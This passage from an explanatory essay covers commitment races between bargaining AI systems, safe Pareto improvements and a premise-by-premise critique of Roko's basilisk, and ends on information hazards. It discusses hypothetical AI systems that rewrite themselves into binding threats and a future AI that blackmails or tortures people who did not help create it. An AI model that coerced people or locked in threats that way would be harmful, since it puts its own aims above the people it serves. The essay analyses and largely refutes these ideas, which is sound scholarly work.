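In further versions, the proposer could find out for free. When the responder would learn whether she had found out, 24% of proposers chose to stay ignorant, compared with 12% when he would not. Deliberate ignorance worked less well than unavoidable ignorance. Responders accepted the €1 offer 58% of the time from proposers who had chosen not to know and 40% of the time from those who had found out, but with 12 responders in one group and 35 in the other, this difference could easily be chance. The gap was wider, at 68% to 40%, when half of all attempts to find out failed,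 so that an ignorant proposer might have tried to find out.

Ignorance can also make you easier to exploit. In a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, described by Conrads and Irlenbusch, negotiators made lower offers to people they knew were unaware of how much money was at stake. It helps not to know about a demand the other side makes to influence you, but not knowing what you are bargaining over gives them a chance to cheat you. Either kind of ignorance affects what the other side demands or offers only if they know about it.

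### The race to commit

If one party can gain by committing without listening, so can the other. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described where this may lead in *The Commitment Races problem*. In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. The simplest case is Chicken, in which two drivers, Alice and Bob, head straight for each other and whoever swerves loses face. Each cell gives Alice's payoff, then Bob's.

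| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he can only swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10, so he swerves. If Bob does this first, Alice has to swerve.

Suppose that Alice is known to check whether the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel before she decides whether to throw out hers. Any driver who knows this will throw his out, because he expects her to see it and swerve, so she gets −1 every time. Suppose instead that she is known to throw hers out without looking. She now gets 1 against every driver who takes this into account and −10 against every driver who also throws his out without looking. If 5% of drivers do this, she averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45. Her average is higher than if she had looked as long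 as fewer than about 18% of drivers throw out their wheels without looking.

Good's theorem does not apply to Alice because other drivers respond to her habit of looking, which gives her a reason to stop. Every other driver can do the same calculation, and the more of them act on it, the more crashes there will be.

Kokotajlo considers agents who care only about the consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation arose. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to threats unless their reputation is worth more. Such agents would do best as a group if they learned a good deal about the world and each other before committing to anything, but each does better individually by committing sooner, while it still knows too little to commit well.

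Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early stops even a clever agent from thinking long enough to find a commitment that would avoid the disaster. He says people seldom ruin each other this way because they cannot bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code. He was not certain that the problem was big.

### First in the order of learning

In a commitment race, the first commitment is the one the other agent learns of before making its own, whatever the clock time. Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel at noon, out of Bob's sight, and Bob throws his out at one o'clock without knowing about hers. They crash even though Alice committed an hour earlier. Now suppose Bob accurately simulates Alice on Monday and finds that she will throw out her wheel on Tuesday, whatever he does. If he gives way on Monday, he has yielded to a commitment she has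 not yet made. As Kokotajlo puts it, each agent learns about the others on its own subjective timeline and submits to whatever commitments it has learned of so far.

An agent that simulates an opponent can receive messages from it. If the agent always makes the best reply to what it finds, the opponent can use those messages to steer it. The row player in Kovařík and colleagues' game lost half its payoff this way because it predicted its opponent perfectly.

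The phrase "moving first" can mislead, though. DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), prefers to ask what each party expects to happen if it looks at the other's commitment. In his example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, bargain through programs registered on a trusted server. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, which would prevent a clash. But Alice has a reason to include a clause that raises her demand if Bob has looked, because someone who looks first probably means to adapt to what he finds. If Bob expects such a clause, he has to choose between a worse deal and a risk of conflict, and he may prefer the risk.

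Bob might instead choose his program without knowing what Alice has committed to, but have it lower his demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. Alice can write a clause to exploit that too. Or they might hope that, being rational, they will reason alike and make compatible demands. DiGiovanni answers that agents can share a decision theory and still have different evidence or model the same problem differently. He does not conclude that conflict is inevitable. Bob's choice depends on how much risk he will accept and what he believes about Alice, and he has an incentive not to improve those beliefs before he commits.

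### Two ideas of a fair share

Agents can lock themselves into a fight even if neither wants to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about bargaining and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, neither can back down.

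The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are standard formulas for a fair division. Under the Nash solution, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose the two systems manage neighbouring farms that share 100 units of water. The larger farm can use all of it, the smaller one can use only 50 units, and every usable unit is worth the same to both. The Nash solution gives each farm 50 units, because 50 × 50 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the larger farm 66.7 units and the smaller one 33.3, so each gets two thirds of its maximum.

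If the larger farm has committed to fight for 66.7 units and the smaller for 50, their demands total 116.7. Each regards the other as the bully. If they had talked before committing, they might have settled on something in between, since almost any division is better for both than a war.

### Whether there is any hurry

An agent in a *commitment race* may not have to rush. According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), an agent can think for as long as it likes provided it does not look at anyone else's commitments in the meantime. It only has to commit before it simulates the others, and before it uses so much computing power on the decision that the others can no longer simulate it.

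Two blind commitments may still clash, so the post proposes graduated penalties. Each side commits to taking a certain share of a pie. It also commits to destroying whatever the other side takes beyond the remainder, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51%, an overlap of two points, the penalties and counter-penalties leave each with 47% and destroy 6% of the pie. If both claim 60%, each ends up with only 20%. The scheme assumes that each side can guess quite closely what the other considers fair.

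It also assumes that an agent can avoid picturing its opponents accurately until it has committed. The post's author began to doubt this within days, and then reported a flaw that might be fatal. An agent may want to add an exception to its commitment, so that it yields to any opponent who became immovable without knowing about the exception. The exception didn't cause these opponents to become immovable, so adding it seems to attract no more of them, and it avoids a ruinous fight. But if agents reason this way, becoming immovable in ignorance is a winning move again, which restarts the race.

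A commenter suggested that refusing such an opponent punishes its earlier decision to become immovable, and so makes such decisions rarer. The author thought this might be right, but the refusal would have to influence opponents who may be too simple to predict it. Despite the flaw, the graduated penalties can still stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

### Updateless agents

An updateless agent does not seem to need to avoid learning what its opponent has committed to. In a game of Chicken, it can see that the other driver has no steering wheel and still drive straight, if that was the best policy beforehand. Opponents who can predict this gain nothing by committing first, just as blackmailers gain nothing by threatening someone they know will refuse.

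The difficulty is working out which policy was best. For Alice, always driving straight is better than yielding if fewer than 18% of drivers have committed blindly, and an updateless agent estimates the share of such drivers from her prior. Suppose she starts by believing it is 5%, when it is really 40%. She then loses an average of 3.4 per encounter, and she has bound herself not to change her policy when she learns the truth. If she lets herself respond to evidence that blind drivers are common, other drivers can supply that evidence by throwing out their steering wheels.

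In his 2024 essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto argues that, in general, an agent has to weigh the usefulness of new information against the risk that others will exploit how she responds to it. She can be updateless about some things and not others, but she has to decide which before she knows what she would have learned.

Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. An agent that cannot instantly work out every consequence of its beliefs has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless, so it is in a commitment race over when to stop thinking. When he first learned of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had not been able to bind himself.

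In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on the problem. A reader objected that a smart agent can follow a policy that makes threatening it irrational, so there is little left to solve. The reply was that the threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected the agent to follow some other policy. Refusing then comes too late to prevent the threat. This is like the refuser in mechanical blackmail who gets a letter by mistake, except that here both sides may have made their mistakes in advance and be unable to correct them.

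### Committing in stages

Another remedy is to delay the commitments that matter most. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes agents that make partial commitments early, such as a promise never to accept less than half, and settle the rest after they have learned more or become able to make subtler commitments. While it waits, such an agent is vulnerable to an opponent that commits to a high demand in the hope of influencing it. The agent can guard against this by closing its information channels until it is ready to commit, and showing the opponent that it has closed them.

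The agent is then in the position of Schelling's buyer who gets no post, and runs the same risk that the other side has also stopped reading letters. DiGiovanni's model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that only two agents deal with each other at a time, so neither has a reputation to consider. Concern for reputation could discourage reckless demands by an agent that expects to meet many others, but it could also make the agent more stubborn, as it does with a union that bargains with many employers.

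Waiting to learn more can cause both sides to miss a beneficial deal, even when nobody exploits the delay. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. Two rivals who cannot tell which of them will win may both want to agree that the winner will share the gains. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has no selfish reason to sign.

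### Making the clash less costly

The remedies so far try to prevent incompatible commitments. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to limit the damage when prevention fails. These are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out. A safe Pareto improvement could leave both demands at 60% and change only what happens when they conflict. The two systems might commit beforehand to simulate the war they would have fought and honour the result. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent.

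Another version uses a surrogate goal, something an agent comes to care about so that threats will target it instead of what the agent originally valued. Suppose the shopkeeper hires a manager who would mind losing a particular empty bottle slightly more than losing the window. The extortionist would rather threaten the bottle, because he can break it without much risk of arrest. He still demands $300, and the manager pays as often as the shopkeeper would have. When the manager refuses, the shopkeeper loses a bottle instead of a $900 window. For this to work, the extortionist must believe that the manager cares about the bottle and will be no harder to extort than the shopkeeper was.

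Parties can also agree to renegotiate. A renegotiation program acts exactly as its owner otherwise would, unless the other side uses one too and their demands clash. It then proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one. In one of the Center's examples, one system demands half the influence over a successor's values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both use renegotiation programs, they keep their demands and still fight when these clash, but without the device.

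Each party has to want to take part, even if everybody would be better off if everybody did. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each would. According to the summary in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton), if all parties adopt the strategies in the 2024 paper, each is guaranteed at least as much as it would get from the deal it likes least. This rules out the catastrophe, but a party may still do no better than if it had given in completely.

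According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the result depends on three assumptions. First, the agents commit independently, so neither can broadcast its commitment first to influence the other, although the Center thinks the argument may hold without this. Second, each agent can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, which is much harder than checking what it did. Third, each believes that an opponent who stays out of the arrangement will not bargain harder against those who join it. The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, which would create a new bargaining problem.

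An agent may demand more when conflict becomes less harmful. A system that expects to fight only simulated wars may demand 70% where it would once have demanded 60%, much as an insured driver may take less care. Its opponent can foresee this and refuse to take part. As a safeguard, the Center proposes that an agent make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined, but researchers have not settled exactly what "would have made" should mean.

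The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. This is because a manager who already cares about the bottle when setting the shop's bargaining policy has something to lose from a reckless one, whereas a shopkeeper who sets the policy beforehand, knowing that only the bottle is at risk, has little reason to avoid one. An AI system that binds itself early to win a commitment race could therefore lose the chance to use a surrogate goal.

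## Roko's basilisk, premise by premise

Acausal blackmail is a supposed threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer. Unlike Schelling's kidnapper, who has to get a note to the family, the blackmailer sends no message and has no causal contact with the victim. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, in which the blackmailer is an artificial intelligence that nobody has built yet. It is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

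### What Roko argued

Roko contributed regularly to LessWrong, a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. On 23 July 2010, Roko published a post arguing that an AI of this kind might do something terrible.

According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, a benevolent superintelligence would wish it had existed sooner because more than 150,000 people die every day and it could have saved them. Roko thought the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risk of human extinction but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. Those who had never heard of the problem would be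 safe, since no threat could have influenced them, while those who had worked out the threat would be in the most danger.

Roko suggested that worried donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate any winnings. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum multiverse, one version of the buyer wins and donates on behalf of the rest. But his main recommendation was to change the AI's design. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* quotes him as saying he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks" in reply to a commenter who said that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to Yudkowsky's institute, not more donations.

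Many later accounts reversed Roko's conclusion. RationalWiki likened the argument to Pascal's wager and presented it as a reason to fund the AI. *Business Insider* said the moral was to help the robots or be killed by them. *A few misconceptions* points out that these accounts never name anyone who used the argument this way. Roko claimed that if people built such an AI, it would torture some of them. That is a reason to help the AI only if someone will build it anyway, and Roko wanted nobody to build it.

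Other LessWrong users promptly rejected his reasoning, both as a case for the AI and as a case against it, but the idea is still well known. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) introduces it as a thought experiment popular among "hyper-rationalists", futurists and effective altruists.

### Alice and Bob

The argument is easier to test with only two agents. Alice is alive now, and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Alice has read Bob's source code and can see that he will reward her if she leaves him a large sum of money and punish her if she does not. The argument that she should pay depends on five premises.

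1. Bob will exist.
2. Bob gains if Alice helps him early.
3. Alice can predict Bob in enough detail.
4. Bob will carry out the punishment if she doesn't help.
5. Alice will give in if she foresees the punishment.

Alice is vulnerable even if she follows CDT. Bob acts after she does, so the punishment is an ordinary effect of her refusing, and she would comply to avoid it. This contradicts the writer David Auerbach, who told readers of *Slate* in 2014 that the basilisk threatened only people who accepted the theories behind it. Bob, however, does need an unusual decision theory, because he has to punish Alice for something he can no longer change.

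Bob must also be able to punish Alice. If she has died, he can punish only a copy of her, reconstructed from surviving records. According to RationalWiki's article, too little information would probably survive to make one, and the threat is empty for anyone who does not regard such a copy as themselves.

### Whether Bob will exist

Alice is certain that Bob will exist, but real people can at most be confident that some superintelligence will, and its character depends on what its builders choose. RationalWiki quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the probability of a friendly AI torturing people for not helping it is about zero, and that he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to behave like that.

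The threat is supposed to make Bob more likely to exist, or at least to exist sooner. It does so only if the people who foresee it decide to help. If they oppose the design, as Roko did, a policy of punishing makes Bob less likely to exist, and he would do better with a reputation for being harmless.

Roko's version of Bob wants early help because he cares about the people who die waiting for him. But if he cares about people, the torture counts against his policy. Later versions therefore drop the benevolence. In these, Bob may want anything that requires him to exist, so he favours whatever makes him exist in more possible futures. Almost any AI would then have a reason to want early help, but nobody would have an obvious reason to build Bob.

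### Punishing people when it is too late

By the time Bob can punish Alice, she has either helped him or not. Under CDT he would leave her alone, because punishing her uses resources and cannot change the past. Alice could see this in his code and ignore him. EDT gives him no reason to punish her either, since he already knows what she did. To carry out the threat, Bob must be updateless or follow something like FDT.

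An AI that starts with CDT may never come to reason this way, even if it can rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein showed with retro blackmail that CDT gives such an AI no reason to change how it responds to predictions based on its original code. This would protect Alice, because she made her prediction before Bob existed.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong moderator's guide for anxious readers, reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky discussed this premise. He called Bob's lack of any incentive to follow through the "most blatant obstacle" to the argument. But he conceded that this objection relies on CDT, and that his own decision theory and most other challenges to CDT call the objection into question.

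Yudkowsky's next objection applies even if Bob is updateless. Bob would rather have Alice believe in the punishment than use resources to carry it out. Yudkowsky compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. For example, two players might get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Under theories like FDT, two players can safely cooperate if each knows enough about the other to be sure that betrayal would be met with betrayal. Bob's equivalent of betrayal is to torture nobody and let people think that he will. Alice would need to know a great deal about him to rule this out, and Yudkowsky asks why she would go to such trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out his threats.

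Bob would also spend resources on punishment only where the threat had failed. If a million people work out the threat and a thousand of them help, he would have to punish 999,000 people who gave him nothing. Some defenders of the argument reply that he could save resources by punishing people in only a small, random share of the futures in which he exists. But this would lower each refuser's risk of punishment by the same proportion, and he could save even more by punishing nobody.

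### What "sufficient detail" means

Yudkowsky first responded in July 2010 with an angry comment, partly in capital letters. He told readers not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might be considering whether to blackmail them, because, he wrote, only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. He thought it obvious that one should accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail, but admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally. He then deleted Roko's post, which led many outsiders to conclude that he believed the argument.

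Yudkowsky's comment was more guarded than its tone suggested. He said that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more of a motive to do evil. But he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about blackmailers in this way would know enough to create the motive, and he was not sure that he knew enough himself. In 2014 he wrote more firmly that nobody on Earth had the knowledge to set themselves up for such blackmail, even if they were trying to, and that as far as he knew the argument did not work. He said there were other obstacles too, which he did not disclose in case his reasoning had a flaw.

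The two statements are compatible. In 2010 he warned that thinking in sufficient detail would create a motive, and in 2014 he denied that anybody could think in that much detail. He did not say how much detail would be sufficient, but we can work this out by asking when punishing is worthwhile for Bob.

Suppose that Alice's help is worth G to Bob and that punishing her would cost him C. If his policy is to punish people who don't help, she expects punishment with probability s. If his policy is never to punish anyone, she expects it with probability t. When she expects punishment, she helps with probability r, and otherwise she does not help. On average, a policy of punishing is worth rsG − (1 − rs)C to Bob, and a policy of never punishing is worth rtG. Punishing is the better policy when

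r(s − t)G > (1 − rs)C.

Suppose that punishing her would take one unit of Bob's resources, that her help is worth 1,000 units to him, and that she has a 50% chance of giving in when she expects punishment. If she has read Bob's code, s is 1 and t is 0. The left side is then 500 units and the right side is 0.5, so Bob should punish. Now suppose that she has only read a blog post about him, which leaves her with a 10% expectation of punishment whatever his real policy is. Her fear is then worth an average of 50 units to Bob under either policy, so punishing her when she refuses would only use up his resources.

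On this account, Bob's motive to punish depends on the difference between s and t. Vividly imagining Bob's punishments may make someone more likely to help him, but the fear raises s and t together, so Bob benefits just as much if he never punishes anyone. Alice's thinking about Bob is "sufficiently detailed" only if her expectations depend on what he would actually do.

The difference can be small, though. In the example, Bob has a motive if Alice's expectation of punishment is 0.2 percentage points higher when he really is a punisher. So it isn't enough to object that people's ideas about superintelligence are crude, because a crude idea would still give the superintelligence a motive if it varied even slightly with the truth.

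*Worrying less about acausal extortion* identifies a different obstacle, the limits of the human brain. According to the guide, vaguely imagining an AI does not count as simulating it, and making a specific conditional deal with one would require at least a planet-sized brain. But the guide also quotes Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about the feasibility of acausal trade. He argues that distant agents could reach agreements without simulating each other, by writing short proofs about what the other would do. If so, people are protected by a lack of information rather than by limited computing power. Even a short proof about an AI has to start from facts about it, such as its source code, and nobody has those facts.

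Defenders answer that Alice has to predict only one of Bob's decisions. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can guess that a strong program will give up a pawn rather than a queen, even though nobody can foresee its every move. If the argument for punishing people is simple, perhaps Alice and Bob both follow it, and her forecast is correct because they reason alike.

The comparison with chess supports a few broad forecasts, for instance that a superintelligence would want energy. Guessing whether it would punish people or only let them worry is much harder, because there are no rules or past games to go by. Sharing an argument with Bob also doesn't help Alice unless he acts on it. He could follow all of her reasoning, notice a consideration she missed, and do something else.

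How Bob models Alice also matters. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), FDT applies most clearly if the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the participant's thoughts. If the predictor uses only categories, such as Scottish and English in MacAskill's example, one could still argue that FDT applies because earlier participants had decision functions too, so imagining a different output from the current participant's function means imagining that the earlier ones chose differently.

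A future AI working from old records might know only that Alice had read a certain blog post. Her private reasoning would then not affect how it treated her, and Roko would be wrong that people who think harder about the threat are in more danger. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* adds that understanding a decision theory, even thoroughly, is different from implementing it. Someone who has studied FDT still makes most decisions the way other people do.

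### Refusal and rival demands

If Alice would refuse no matter what she foresaw, r is zero and Bob gains nothing by punishing her. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same reasoning in their analysis of the mechanical blackmail problem. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question posted on LessWrong, objects that humans cannot commit themselves with complete certainty. If there are a great many copies of you, some will probably give in, which may be enough to make the threat worthwhile.

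The objection is sound if Alice can inspect Bob's real policy. With s at 1, t at 0 and the same payoffs as before, Bob should punish if Alice gives in more than about one time in 1,000, so she would still be worth threatening if she refused 99% of the time. But if her expectations don't depend on his real policy, he has no motive to punish her, however easily she gives in.

Hardly anyone seems to give in to the threat. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* says that nobody has changed their investments because of the basilisk, and attributes this to laziness and the limits of human psychology. The same commenter had met two people who hoped, independently of Roko's idea, that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely.

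Refusing can deter Bob only if his policy depends on whether people refuse. Somebody could build an AI that punished people regardless. That AI would be dangerous because of its builders' choices, and giving in to imagined threats would not stop them from building it.

Even if Alice is willing to give in, she has to know what to do. For every AI that would punish people for not helping it, one can imagine a rival that would punish them for helping. Making one more likely to exist usually makes the other less likely. Defenders reply that the two are not equally probable, because Roko's version is the one people have heard of and because most AIs would want to exist. But how well known an idea is today has little influence on which AI people eventually build or what that AI wants. Alice cannot choose sensibly because she does not know which rival is more likely or which of her actions would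 help it.

*Is acausal extortion possible?* finds this reply unsatisfying because it seems to imply that you will be tortured whatever you do. But in that case you have no reason to obey anybody, since a threat can influence you only if you think complying will make you safer.

### If Alice might be a simulation

Several defences suppose that the victim may already be inside the blackmailer's simulation. According to RationalWiki, Stuart Armstrong introduced this idea in a February 2010 LessWrong post, and Roko did not use it. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* credits the idea to Roko and builds a version without acausal deals.

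The post asks whether you should do everything you can to create an observer who is asking this same question and will suffer horribly if the answer is no. If you answer no, you may be one of those observers yourself, created by someone who answered yes. In that case the punisher is in causal contact with you, so you don't have to predict a distant stranger. The post also suggests a motive for the punisher, who may fear being in a simulation too and being punished for failing to punish you.

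The post supports this with a calculation. Suppose that one person in 10,000 asks the question in the ordinary world, whereas almost every observer is asking it in a universe full of these simulations. Finding yourself asking it then multiplies the odds that you live in the second kind of universe by 10,000. But the result depends on the odds you start with. If you start by giving such a universe one chance in a billion, you end with about one in 100,000. Such a universe can exist only if many agents answered yes and then spent resources on the simulations, which is what the argument was supposed to make believable. The post's author also came to doubt the calculation, because on another way of counting, exactly one observer is you in either universe, so asking the question is no evidence of which one you live in.

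One reply on the same page is that the people who worry most about blackmail are blackmailers. An agent that believed in such punishments would be busy placating its own simulator and would have little reason to spend effort on people who died long ago. If it punished them only because it feared being punished for not doing so, its simulator would need a similar fear, and so on up the chain, and the fear might have no basis at any level.

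The possibility of being a simulation can also give a causal decision theorist a reason to do what a predictor wants. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers an agent in Newcomb's problem who thinks she is equally likely to be the real participant or the predictor's simulation. If she cares about what the real participant gets, taking one box is worth $499,500 more to her under CDT than taking both.

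What Alice should do depends on why Bob is running the simulation. If he wants to find out whether threats would work on her, she should refuse, as a simulated victim of mechanical blackmail should. If he only wants to punish those who refuse, she might spare herself by complying, but the money a simulated Alice gives away cannot help build a real Bob.

*Is acausal extortion possible?* uses simulation to defend the premise that Alice can predict her blackmailer. It accepts that no human can model a superintelligence, so it makes the blackmailer an alien of ordinary intelligence who controls one. The alien has the superintelligence simulate other branches of the multiverse, notices that you have thought of this possibility, and decides to torture a vast number of copies of you unless you take some action X. The post argues that such an alien would be easier to model than a superintelligence,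 and that one certainly exists if every possible outcome happens in some branch.

An ordinary mind may be simpler than a superintelligent one, but you still need to know something specific about it. Nobody knows anything about this alien, including what X is, and you can't comply with an unknown demand. The post suggests that aliens would tend to have similar goals, so their demands would not be random, but it doesn't name a likely demand. The alien would also have to care about what you do in a branch it can never reach.

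The premises are more plausible when both parties are AI systems. The first commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that an AI probably couldn't extort a human in this way, but worries about what happens once AI has been developed, when that reassurance no longer applies. One AI system might have another's source code, in which case s − t could be close to 1. The threatened system would have to rely on its opponent knowing that it refuses threats, which wouldn't protect it if the opponent had committed to the threat before learning this.

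## Ideas that harm the people who hold them

Fear of Roko's basilisk has given at least one person nightmares, although the idea has probably never led a superintelligence to have a reason to hurt anyone. An idea can do harm even when nobody is using it for blackmail, and some ideas do harm because they are true.

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Suppose a shopkeepers' association warns its members that thieves could get in through their skylights. A burglar who hears the warning and had never considered skylights now has a plan. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, because the general idea is enough for anyone able to work out the details. Another burglar already knew about skylights, along with a hundred other ways into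 a building, but learns from the warning which one to try. This is an attention hazard, and it grows as people concentrate more on their worst weakness, because they shorten an enemy's search for it.

The warning may also harm the shopkeepers. One has iron bars across his skylight but still lies awake listening for footsteps on the roof. Bostrom lists distraction and distress as hazards in their own right, and adds that a vivid description can cause reactions that a dry one would not.

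Bostrom deliberately excludes harm done by false information from his definition of an information hazard. If Roko's argument is unsound, the basilisk is therefore at most an indirect information hazard in his sense. The fact that an intelligent person once made the argument might harm a reader who assumes that intelligent people are right about such things. A false but frightening argument harms people who believe it or cannot quite dismiss it, so a good refutation can reduce the harm. When the dangerous information is true, such as the fact that a building has an unbarred skylight, further discussion only helps the burglar. Someone who has just come across an alarming argument may not know which kind of idea it is.

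### Warnings that reached al-Qaeda

Attention hazards are hard to document because attackers seldom record where they got their ideas. In late 2001, however, the *Wall Street Journal* journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes an April 1999 message to Atif in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make.

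Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In 1997, Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of a biological agent could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true, since Tenet was speaking of such weapons in general.

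The memo is a single message, and Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a summary of the *Journal*'s report, says only that al-Zawahiri "apparently" wrote it. Osama bin Laden had also declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so the group already wanted such weapons. The memo is good evidence that Western warnings influenced what al-Qaeda looked for, but weaker evidence that they made the group want such weapons in the first place. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) go further in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, saying that American concern prompted the programme. They also give the older example of Japan, which took Western powers' renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own.

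Al-Qaeda's programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first specialist achieved so little that al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the invasion of Afghanistan disrupted his successor's work. Pita and Gunaratna note that even large military programmes have struggled to make such weapons, and that Aum failed despite having plenty of money. Al-Zawahiri was therefore misled by the claim that had attracted him, that the weapons were simple to make, and a more accurate warning would have made them less appealing.

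### The ban on LessWrong

Roko had written in his post that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was worried enough about being punished to have "terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky removed the post. In an angry reply, reproduced in LessWrong's article on the affair, he said he wanted to spare people nightmares and did not want anyone to give distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He also banned the subject from the site for several years.

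Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and since no variant could benefit a reader, he saw no reason to take the risk. He was also indignant that someone who believed an idea could get its readers tortured had posted it on the public internet. He compared this to a science-fiction story by David Langford in which vandals paint a mind-erasing image on walls for strangers to see.

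This is a reasonable argument for not publishing the idea. If reading something cannot help you, even a small chance of harm is a reason to avoid it. But people who had already read the post could benefit from learning what was wrong with it. Other users had pointed out the flaws, and Yudkowsky deleted their objections along with the post.

A few months later, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong's users really believed in an idea too horrible to discuss. RationalWiki's coverage grew into a separate article, whose editors mistakenly thought Roko supported the AI. The article remained the main source on the affair for several years, because the people best placed to correct it could not discuss the subject on LessWrong. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. In March 2025, the website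 IFLScience still presented Roko's basilisk as a "banned" idea that people might regret reading about.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* calls the affair a "spectacular failure" at controlling supposedly dangerous information, and LessWrong's article agrees that the ban backfired. Nobody knows how far the idea would have spread without the ban, since a story about a vengeful machine might have been popular anyway. But censorship can publicise what it tries to suppress. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. It is clearer that the ban made the idea harder to correct, because a misreading that Roko's own text would have disproved lasted for years.

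### Why reassurance can fail

According to RationalWiki, some people have suffered serious distress over ideas like the basilisk even though they were fairly sure the ideas were silly. Some LessWrong users have tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that a future AI could not reconstruct them. Nobody has counted the people affected. LessWrong's article quotes the user Gwern as saying that only a few people seem to take the basilisk very seriously.

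For those few, a counterargument may bring little relief. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* follows up on its writer's request to LessWrong's users for counterarguments, and examines whether each reply holds up. The post warns that it may be seriously distressing and advises anxious readers to pause, because carrying on while anxious "risks instantiating its object". This means that worrying about the threat might help make it real, which gives anxious readers another reason to worry.

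Each counterargument deals with one version of the threat, so a frightened reader can look for a version it misses. If he is told that no human can predict a superintelligence, he imagines an alien who is easier to predict. When he hears that nobody knows what the alien wants, he starts to guess. He will feel safe only when he has an answer to every version, including those nobody has thought of yet. Yudkowsky kept some of his own objections to himself, which does little to reassure him.

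One answer that covers many versions of the threat is better, such as the point that a blackmailer gains nothing by punishing people who cannot tell whether it would punish them. But someone who is already fairly sure the threat is silly may not need another argument. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* also gives a practical reason to stop thinking about the threat, which is that even if some rare case were dangerous, thinking about it would presumably do more harm than good. The guide says such advice is hard to follow.

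### The white bear experiments

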